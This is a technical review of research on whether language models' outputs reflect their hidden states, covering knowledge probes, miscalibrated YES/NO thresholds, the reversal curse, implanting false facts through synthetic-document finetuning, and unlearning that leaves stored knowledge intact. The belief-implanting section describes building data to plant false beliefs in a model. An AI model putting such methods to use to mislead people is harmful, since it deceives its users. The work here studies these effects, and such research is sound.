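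Paraphrasing also requires judging whether two wordings count as the same answer. One paraphrase replaced "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" with "Streak test", the technical name for the procedure. A model might link that name to identifying minerals without knowing what the test involves. Janeiro and colleagues had coauthors check only 20 paraphrases per language. Both English annotators rejected one because the question asked for two terms and the paraphrase gave a longer description.

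Larger models are sensitive to wording too. Janeiro and colleagues tested four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, in English and Spanish. The models scored 3.0 to 7.3 points higher in English on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, and 4.7 to 6.9 points higher on HellaSwag. Using the best of several wordings reduced these gaps by only 0.9 to 1.4 points. With a larger pool of paraphrases from three different models, Qwen's gap on ARC-Challenge fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points. Unlike the small models, these four didn't learn from matched English and Spanish text, so the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in their ability in each language.

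## Correct answers that output probabilities miss

A language model may give a wrong answer the highest probability even though a probe can identify the right one from the model's hidden states. Then the readout assumption fails, because the output doesn't reflect what the hidden states encode about the answer. Two studies that tested this seem to disagree. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) found that probes ranked answers to factual questions much better than any score it computed from the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that most of what a probe recovers is already in the output probabilities, and that the model's answers don't reflect it because the threshold between YES and NO is in the wrong place.

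### Ranking the answers to a question

Gekhman and colleagues measure how well a model knows a fact by how well it ranks possible answers to a question about it. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count the pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $B$ the set of incorrect ones and $S$ the score, the model's knowledge is

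$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}[S(a) > S(b)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The set $A$ can contain several wordings of the right answer, and a model reaches $K = 1$ only if it ranks all of them above every wrong answer.

The result depends on the score, and the researchers compared four:

- The answer probability, which is the string probability of the answer after the question.
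- The length-normalised probability, which is the inverse of the answer's perplexity.
- P(True), for which they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of "correct".
- The output of a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it has read the question and the answer.

The first three use only the model's output. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than all three, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

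One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's scores for two correct and four incorrect answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Answer | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
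| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so it gets three of the eight pairs right, or 0.375. Normalising for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" and leaves two correct pairs. P(True) gets five pairs right. It gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as correct.

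The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but all its scores are below 0.5, the usual threshold for a classifier. With that threshold, it would reject every answer, including the right ones. This doesn't affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### Results for three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. They chose facts that are hard to guess: who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, each model generated 1,000 answers by random sampling and one by always taking the most probable token. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged which answers were correct. If a tested model hadn't generated the reference answer, the researchers added it to that model's answers.

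In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher $K$ than any of the output scores. Its average advantage over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. These percentages are relative, so if the best output score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% advantage would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly.

P(True) was the best output score in every combination, which makes the result more convincing than if the comparison had been with answer probability. Answer probability is at a disadvantage here for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge. Different wordings of the right answer split the probability between them. The probability is also computed before the model has processed the answer, while the probe uses a hidden state from afterwards. And most wrong answers are on the list because they were probable enough for the model to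 generate, whereas the researchers added the reference answer however improbable it was. P(True) avoids the first two problems because the model is given each answer and rates it separately, and the third affects it less directly.

For some questions, the model gave the right answer almost no probability. In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 generated answers was correct. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so the right answer probably had a lower probability than that, even with all its wordings added together. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one although the model had never generated it. Chance is unlikely to explain most of these cases, since the models seem to have produced more than 200 different answers to each marriage question on average, judging by how many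 the researchers had to label.

The practical benefit of the probe was smaller. Choosing the most probable token at every step gave the right answer to 21.2% of questions, averaged over the three models. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the most probable one raised this to 22.3%, and choosing by the probe's score raised it to 23.7%. The probe can't select an answer that the model never generates, and adding the reference answers where they were missing raised its accuracy to 32.0%.

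### Truth and text probability

True statements are often more probable than false ones, so a probe trained to detect truth might be detecting probability instead. Gekhman and colleagues' training data don't rule this out. They used questions that the model answered correctly when it always chose the most probable token, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at random. The correct answer was therefore usually the more probable one. They did avoid made-up wrong answers, which are often so improbable that a probe could reject them by their low probability alone.

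However, a probe that had learned only text probability should rank answers about as well as answer probability does, but theirs ranked them much better. In the Volvo example, it ranked "Volvo Buses", one of the least probable answers, first and "BMW", the most probable, fifth.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) addressed the problem by using sets of simple statements in which true statements are not reliably more probable than false ones. The table shows how strongly a statement's truth correlates with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gives it.

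| Statements | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | The city of Toronto is in Canada | 0.85 |
| City locations with "not" | The city of Paris is not in France | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "carne" means "meat" | 0.95 |
| Spanish words with "not" | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" | −0.89 |

The correlation reverses because "not" does little to change which word the model predicts. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false.

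Marks and Tegmark also built a set of 10,000 texts that make no factual claim. Each ends with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one, so a probe fitted to this set learns to detect probability. The probe classified the Spanish statements accurately because nearly all the probable ones are true. It did worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where true statements are less probable.

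A probe fitted only to the plain city statements could still rely partly on probability, or on how closely a city is associated with a country. Adding the negated statements makes these cues unreliable, because they point to true statements in one half of the data and false ones in the other. Probes fitted to both sets worked better on new datasets, mainly on the negated Spanish statements. This is good evidence that these models' hidden states contain information about truth that probability doesn't.

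Their interventions provide weaker evidence on this point. The researchers added a probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then measured how far the model's TRUE or FALSE label moved. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one. For example, suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.5, it closes 1.1 of the 1.4 gap, an effect of 0.79.

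In LLaMA-2-70B, the difference-of-means direction from the plain and negated city statements had an effect of 0.81 on false statements and 0.95 on true ones. The direction fitted to text probability had an effect of 0.68 on false statements and 0.27 on true ones. The probability direction may have worked this well because the researchers tested it on the plain Spanish statements, in which truth and probability almost coincide.

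A probe can also detect a property that correlates with truth instead of truth itself. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they can't tell whether their probes detect truth or common belief. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models with statements that are neither true nor false. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, which suggests that the probes were partly detecting properties other than truth. Probes trained with a third class for such statements did considerably better.

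Even if a truth direction isn't a probability direction, hidden states may encode truth less clearly for improbable text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made true and false statements less like ordinary text by adding typos, negating them, reordering their clauses or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested probes on the altered statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, all methods separated the original statements of one dataset with an AUC of at least 0.96, but the AUC fell as the statements' average perplexity rose. It fell more steeply for P(True) than for the probes. Some of the decline could occur because a typo in a name or a translation error removes the information needed to judge the statement.

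### A model that always answers YES

The second study begins with a much larger mismatch between hidden states and answers. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They wrote out 30 logical structures for 20 topics each, and paired every valid conclusion with an invalid one that differed by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES to all 1,200 items, so half its answers were right, but they carried no information about validity.

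The researchers then trained a linear probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. Comparing the model's own scores for YES and NO, which requires no trained probe, gave an AUC of 0.887.

This comparison applies the earlier formula for the relative probability of two tokens to YES and NO. With $h$ as the last hidden state before the answer, the difference between the two logits, called the margin, is

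$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h$$

If the model has to choose one of the two words, it answers YES when the margin $m$ is above 0 and NO when $m$ is below 0. In Qwen3-0.6B, $m$ tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above 0 for every item, so the model would answer YES every time. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above 0.

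The answers can therefore be uninformative for three reasons. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the margin equals the first. The table shows one valid and one invalid item in each case.

| Regime | Valid item | Invalid item | What is wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | (3.5, 0) | (2.5, 0) | The margins differ, but both are above 0 | Moving the threshold to 3 |
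| Concealed | (3, 2) | (3, −2) | Only the second number differs, and the margin ignores it | A probe, or a change to the hidden state |
| Absent | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | The hidden states don't differ | Nothing |

Villuri and colleagues distinguish the regimes by comparing the margin's AUC with the probe's. If the margin's AUC is high, the model is miscalibrated. If only the probe's is high, the information is concealed. If both are low, the information is absent, or at least no linear probe can find it. Only the concealed regime violates the readout assumption for the probabilities themselves. In the miscalibrated regime, the information reaches the probabilities but is lost when the model turns them into an answer.

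A real model can fall between the miscalibrated and concealed regimes. Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated, since the margin reaches an AUC of 0.887. The probe adds a further 0.076 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096), which is the concealed part.

### Correcting the threshold

If the threshold is the main problem, changing that one number should improve the answers. Villuri and colleagues chose the best threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the 30th, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold averaged 2.93, which means the model should answer YES only when YES has at least about 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO.

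Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labels, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. The correction also depends on the prompt. A threshold fitted to one phrasing of the question gave only 63–75% accuracy on phrasings with very different offsets.

Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01 above it, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. The order of the items changed less, and their ranks before and after had a correlation of 0.79. The examples seem to have helped mainly by moving the margins rather than by teaching the model to recognise valid conclusions.

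Villuri and colleagues then varied the question's phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options in five models from three families. Over 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some such relation is inevitable, because a model whose margins are all on one side of the threshold can't do better than chance on a balanced test. The AUC of the margin is more informative, and it varied much less than accuracy. The wording mostly moved the threshold relative to the margins and left the ranking fairly stable.

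The larger Qwen3 models had little need of a new threshold:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers correct (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Forced choice of YES or NO correct (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Margin with fitted threshold correct (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could answer freely because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO. Forcing a choice between YES and NO by reading the margin instead of the generated text, with the threshold left at 0, raises the 8B model's score from 84.8% to 94.3%. Villuri and colleagues present their rise to 94.2% as a result of reading the margin with a fitted threshold, but the fitted threshold adds nothing at 8B.

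The concealed part was also small in the larger models, at 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B. It may still matter for individual errors, since a probe trained on other structures was correct on 63.4% of the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong.

### Plausibility, mazes and visible clues

The probe's AUC of 0.964 overstates how well the 0.6B model follows the logic, because an invalid conclusion can look implausible even without the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still separate the conclusions with an AUC of 0.817. The AUC without premises was 0.933 for negated conclusions. When the invalid conclusion kept the same words but switched who did what, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The hidden states do carry information that depends on the premises, but a probe can classify many items with little of that information.

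A maze task rules out plausibility as a cue. The model reads an ant's moves on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", and has to determine whether the ant ends up at a given position. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone provides no clue. When the moves were removed, a probe's AUC was exactly 0.500, which is chance level.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little information to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues describe this as a smaller version of the logic result, but here most of what the probe finds on the short paths isn't in the margin, since the probe is 0.204 above chance and the margin only 0.087. In the one task that rules out plausibility, the readout assumption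 fails mainly because information is concealed.

The same study found a different problem with probes when the models had to write the conclusion themselves. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the hidden states. For the 4B model, under strict grading by two strong language models, the features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments or incomplete conclusions, which are easy to recognise without the hidden states. With cruder labels based on matching keywords, the probe scored higher, at 0.856, but still below the text features, at 0.870.

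### What a threshold can and can't explain

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, and cite Gekhman and colleagues, who found a 40% gap, as an example. But their threshold explanation can't account for that gap, because $K$ doesn't depend on a threshold.

P(True) shows this directly. Gekhman and colleagues labelled "correct" as A and "incorrect" as B, and calculated the probability of A using only these two letters:

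$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

P(True) increases with the margin $z_A - z_B$, so both rank the answers the same way. The earlier study therefore already compared its probe with the kind of margin the later study recommends as a baseline.

In the Volvo example, the P(True) scores correspond to margins of 3.89 for "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", 2.77 for "BMW" and 2.53 for "Volvo". Subtracting 3 from every margin would make the model reject "BMW" and "Volvo", both of which it had accepted, but $K$ would still be 0.625 because the order would be the same. $K$ compares only answers to the same question, so it wouldn't change even if the size of the shift varied from question to question. An AUC computed over all questions together could change, because it also compares answers to different questions.

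The probe's advantage over the margin is the figure to compare with the 40% gap. In the logic task, the AUC rises from 0.887 to 0.964 in the 0.6B model, a relative gain of 8.7%, and from 0.980 to 0.989 in the 8B model, a gain of 0.9%. Gekhman and colleagues found relative gains of 14% to 57% in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. AUC and $K$ aren't identical, but both measure the share of pairs ranked in the right order, so the two studies did find gaps of very different sizes.

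Differences between the tasks could be responsible. In the logic task, the prompt contains all the information needed, and an invalid conclusion differs from the valid one by a single edit. The factual questions require the model to recall an obscure fact from training and compare the right answer with wrong ones to which it also gives high probability. Once a model is large enough to do the logic task well, its margin is almost perfect, so the probe has little room to improve on it. The probe has much more room in the factual task, where the models' first answers were right only about a fifth of the time.

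Other findings by Villuri and colleagues could explain part of the factual gap, though the threshold can't. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the larger models' margins sometimes reversed. In one arrangement, the 4B model's AUC was 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The conclusion's validity still affected the output, but the model had matched it to the wrong letter. P(True) in the factual study also relies on letters. It can't have been reversed to that extent, since it beat the other output scores, but an unreliable link between letter and meaning could lower its $K$. Repeating the factual test with the letters swapped, and with words in place of letters, would show how much of the probe's advantage remains.

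As in the study of possible and impossible events, the researchers fitted the probe (here on 2,000 labelled questions) but not the output scores. This difference matters more here because they define hidden knowledge as requiring the probe to beat every possible function of the output probabilities, and they tested three. A classifier trained on the answer probability and on P(True) under several wordings would be a stronger competitor to the probe.

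The answer-text baseline is a smaller concern for the factual result than for studies of longer texts, because the candidates are mostly short names, so fragments and length should matter little. Ranking within a question also prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising easy questions. The probe could still learn which kinds of name tend to be correct, and a probe given the answer without the question would measure this.

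### Multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice test, the model chooses the option with the highest logit, so adding the same amount to every option's logit doesn't change its choice. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one linear probe to predict the right option from the hidden state just before the answer, and another to predict the option the model would choose. The table shows the model's accuracy and then the first probe's.

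| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 → 80.1 | 56.7 → 76.3 |
| BBQ, questions about age | 83.2 → 92.5 | 59.9 → 89.1 |
| BBQ, questions about religion | 79.6 → 80.3 | 67.6 → 78.1 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 47.8 → 50.3 | 32.6 → 36.6 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2 → 65.4 | 54.7 → 54.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 → 90.9 | 85.0 → 85.2 |

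On most tests of factual knowledge, the probe did hardly better than the model, sometimes even when the model had room to improve. Llama, for example, answered only 54.7% of the MMLU science questions correctly. The large factual gap in the ranking study therefore doesn't carry over to these benchmarks. Choosing among three or four listed options may hide less of what a model knows than recalling a name does, and counting only the top choice misses changes lower in the ranking.

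The large gaps on TruthfulQA and BBQ have more than one possible explanation. Park and colleagues suggest that the models represent the right answer internally but tend to output a definite one. On BBQ, the correct option is "undetermined" in about half the questions, but Llama chose it in only 13–27% of cases, compared with 38–51% for the probe. However, the probe was trained on labelled BBQ questions, so it could have learned that this option is often correct. A simple comparison would be to add a fixed bonus to the model's output score for "undetermined", whichever letter it has, and see how the result compares with the probe. Similarly, TruthfulQA's questions target popular misconceptions, so a probe trained on them could learn to score familiar claims lower.

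Park and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. For a single option, let $w$ be the direction of the probe that predicts the model's choice, $p = w \cdot h$ its score, and $k$ the score from the probe for the right answer. The smallest change to $h$ that makes the two scores equal is

$$h' = h + \frac{k - p}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Without the probes' constant terms, $p$ is 2 when $h$ is (1, 3) and $w$ is (2, 0). To reach a $k$ of −4, the method changes only the first number in $h$, giving (−2, 3). The full method, called KAPPA, does this for all options at once and can strengthen the change.

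KAPPA, applied to six layers, raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. Adding the same difference-of-means vector to every hidden state raised it to 62.3%. In Qwen, KAPPA raised accuracy from 58.8% to 64.1%. The intervention does more than raise the logit of the right answer's symbol. The directions it changes are at an average angle of about 65–70° to the output rows for the answer symbols at the layers involved. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, where the answers were numbered 1 to 4, also brought Llama's choices on the BBQ age questions, where the answers were labelled A to C, closer to those of the probe for the right answer.

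These results show that changing the hidden states can bring the model's choice into line with the probe, which a common threshold shift could not do, but they don't show that the probe reads a general signal of truth. Most probes transferred poorly between benchmarks, and the exceptions were mostly between benchmarks that test similar skills. When Qwen answered in its own words, KAPPA raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 41.7% to 44.2% and lowered it on GSM8k from 91.6% to 90.7%.

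## Facts added or removed by training

When a probe finds a right answer that a model doesn't give, researchers usually can't tell whether the model read that fact during training. In some experiments they can, because they wrote the training text themselves or can search all of it. They can then check a likelihood score against three separate claims:

- The text was seen, meaning that the training data included a statement of the fact.
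- The fact is stored, meaning that the trained model can reproduce it under some conditions, or that its hidden states carry it.
- The fact is treated as true, meaning that the model relies on it in other tasks and keeps to it when challenged.

A model can read a sentence once and retain nothing from it, or retain a claim that it treats as fiction.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about invented celebrities, who could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. One was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. A further 30 appeared in both orders, to help the models learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact and tested the models on new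 wordings.

The largest model did well only when the question followed the training order. When the training text put the description first, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time but the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and never gave the right name.

A wrong answer might hide a smaller gain in probability, so Berglund and colleagues also compared log-probabilities. They took the facts with the name first, prompted the models with the description, and scored the correct name and a random incorrect name from the training set. These are the averages over three training runs for each model:

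| GPT-3 model | Correct name | Random name |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | −10.84 | −10.32 |
| 1.3B | −10.56 | −9.98 |
| 6.7B | −10.39 | −9.62 |
| 175B | −13.61 | −13.41 |

None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference in probability between the correct name and a random one, and in 11 of them the correct name was less probable. The choice of random names may have contributed to this result. If some came from the facts that put the description first, the models had been trained to produce those names after a description.

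Each run tested only 30 facts, so its result is imprecise. In the run most favourable to the correct name, that name's log-probability was 0.28 higher, with a rough 95% interval of −0.9 to 1.4, so that run alone can't exclude a fourfold rise in probability. Even that would be tiny compared with the effect of training in the matching order, which made the correct name the model's top answer almost every time.

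The models could not reverse a fact learned in training, but they could reverse one stated in the prompt. With the fact in the prompt, all but the smallest scored 100% in both directions.

### Why a failed reversal doesn't show that the fact is missing

The model produced half the descriptions when given the names, though it never produced a name when given the description. It had therefore stored at least those facts in some form, but a researcher who only gave it descriptions would have concluded that it had learned nothing.

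If the name $n$ and the description $d$ were two events in one probability distribution, Bayes' theorem would link the two directions:

$$P(n \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid n)\,P(n)}{P(d)}$$

Raising $P(d \mid n)$ would then raise $P(n \mid d)$ too, unless the overall probabilities of the name and the description changed to compensate. But a language model assigns probabilities to strings, and "Daphne Barrington is the director" and "The director is Daphne Barrington" are different strings. Training can make the first very probable without changing the probability of the second, and this breaks no rule of probability.

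A researcher could score in the other direction, as with the reversed COPA questions, by putting each of the 30 names before the description and choosing the name that makes the description most probable. A model that can recite half the descriptions should do much better than chance. The reverse score therefore violates the single-wording assumption, here because of word order rather than synonyms.

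The test is fair only if the learned fact supports its reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms doesn't always produce a valid question. "Daphne is a director", for example, doesn't imply that any given director is Daphne. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions meant to fit only one person.

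### Explanations for the curse

Berglund and colleagues suggested that learning "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A. The training step doesn't reward adding information about A to the representation of B, because the model never has to predict A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports the idea that the training objective matters. GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%.

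Another explanation is that most facts are rare in the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the curse therefore persists even after training on the whole internet. When they trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, the models became much better at reversing facts. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) instead attributes the curse to the model's concepts being inconsistent and entangled with one another.

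Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what changes inside a model when training removes the reversal curse. Ordinary next-token training still gave close to 0% accuracy on reversed facts. When they instead trained Gemma-3-4B on each sentence with parts blanked out, followed by the full sentence, its accuracy on the invented celebrities reached 45.0%. BERT-Large, a masked model, reached 86.4%. Both scores fell to 0% when the researchers never blanked out the name that came first. The models evidently had to be trained to predict the name from the rest of the sentence, which is close to training on the reversed fact.

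Coda-Forno and colleagues found little evidence of a single shared fact in the models' hidden states. The state from which a model predicts B given A was far from the state from which it predicts A given B. A linear probe also failed to find a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, and in Gemma it couldn't distinguish that step from a step to an unrelated fact. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

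This is suggestive, but the two states would differ anyway because each leads to a different answer, and a shared memory could supply both. The researchers also note that a nonlinear link might exist. Still, their result shows that a model can pass the test in both directions when no single representation of the fact can be detected, so correct outputs are weak evidence that such a representation exists.

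### Reversed questions in recent models

Real facts show a milder asymmetry. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33% of the time. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro met this standard for 95–98% of the facts.

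For facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% of reversed ones. When it generated intermediate reasoning before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine.

Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The multiple-choice result doesn't require this explanation. When asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis among the options, a model can use the forward fact about Oasis to recognise the answer. Wikipedia facts may also appear elsewhere in the training data in the opposite order, which Berglund's invented facts could not. The new results show that reversed questions are now much less of a problem for well-documented facts, but not that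 models have overcome the original failure.

Reasoning may help in the same way. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model that proposes candidate names, then checks each against what it has learned about that person. This helped on Berglund's dataset, but strict reversal from training alone remained difficult, and putting the facts in the prompt still worked best.

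### Implanted false facts

In the reversal experiments, models gave low scores to facts they had stored. A high score can also mislead, because a model may repeat a claim without treating it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama-3.3-70B. These ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

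Their most successful method was synthetic document finetuning. Another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text. They compared this method with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, which edits selected weights directly and performed poorly throughout.

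To measure generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the false fact without asking about it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. To measure robustness, they told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against that fact for four turns.

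They also trained a standard truth probe on ordinary true and false statements and checked whether it classified the false claim as true and the fact that claim had replaced as false. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B and trained an adversarial probe to separate true from false statements across these topics and 20 others. They always tested this probe on a topic it hadn't been trained on.

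| Measure | System prompt | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks | Usually | Usually |
| Keeps to the claim when challenged | Often not | Usually, except for obvious falsehoods |
| Standard probe classifies the claim as true | Usually | Usually, except for obvious falsehoods |
| Adversarial probe separates the claim from true statements | Usually | Usually, except for the most plausible claims |

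A likelihood score would have done little to distinguish training on the documents from asserting the claim in a system prompt. Training directly lowers the perplexity of text that assumes the claim, and the prompt should also make the claim more probable. The standard probe doesn't separate the methods well either, because with a system prompt it may detect the claim in the prompt rather than what the model would maintain without it. Only the challenges and the adversarial probe showed a clear difference.

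One model also gave conflicting outputs after training on the inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Because the model's treatment of the law depended on the task, no single score could show whether it took the law to be true. Longer reasoning rarely changed an implanted belief in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, although the researchers tested this with only six facts.

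The model defended claims of intermediate plausibility, but the adversarial probe could still distinguish them from true statements. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't establish that the model disbelieves a claim. When they analysed the probe, they found features for false and hypothetical statements, but also features for how normal or surprising a text is. The synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may partly detect the documents' style. The behavioural tests also mostly used the 70-billion-parameter model, while the adversarial probe used the smaller one with 40 facts implanted at once.

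*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training a model on synthetic documents placed after a statement of the relevant facts. The trained model stuck to facts in its prompt better than the original model did, but in long conversations it abandoned them more easily than models trained on a single implanted fact abandoned theirs.

### Unlearning and residual traces

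Unlearning is further training meant to stop a model from producing certain information, such as private data or hazardous knowledge. Some methods directly lower the probability of the unwanted text. If the text's perplexity then rises, the training has achieved its immediate aim, but the model may still store the fact.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formalises this with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $H$ the hidden state and $Y$ the output. Because the model computes $Y$ from $H$, the output can't reveal more about the fact than the hidden state does:

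$$I(S; Y) \le I(S; H)$$

The inequality places no upper limit on $I(S; H)$. If the answer is one of two equally likely names, the hidden state can carry the one bit needed to tell them apart while the output carries none. Training that changes only the final step, and is intended to break the readout assumption, can produce this result.

Whether real unlearning works this way depends on where it changes the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) ran the same inputs through models before and after unlearning and compared the hidden states by cosine similarity, which measures how close two vectors are in direction. In five languages, the states stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, though they changed somewhat more for Chinese, and diverged sharply only in later layers. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changes the final steps towards the output and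 leaves the stored knowledge largely intact.

High similarity between hidden states can't alone establish that a fact is still represented. If the fact accounts for 1% of a hidden state's squared length, removing it completely still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original. Probing for the fact would be a more direct test.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) used such probes on classifiers, which assign inputs to classes instead of predicting text. Accuracy on the forgotten class dropped to nearly zero within the first few training steps, but a linear probe could still identify the class almost as well as before. However, a model that had never seen the class might also separate it from the others, using features learned from other data, so the probe's success alone doesn't show that a memory of the forgotten examples survived.

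An unlearned model should be compared with a model retrained from the start without the data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) made this comparison for several unlearning methods and found that even when a method produced convincing outputs, the model's hidden states often still differed from the retrained model's. Unlearning moved the hidden states for the forgotten data partly in the same direction as retraining, but it caused even more disturbance to the hidden states for data the model was supposed to keep. Some of the mismatch may therefore be damage from unlearning rather than remaining knowledge of the forgotten data.

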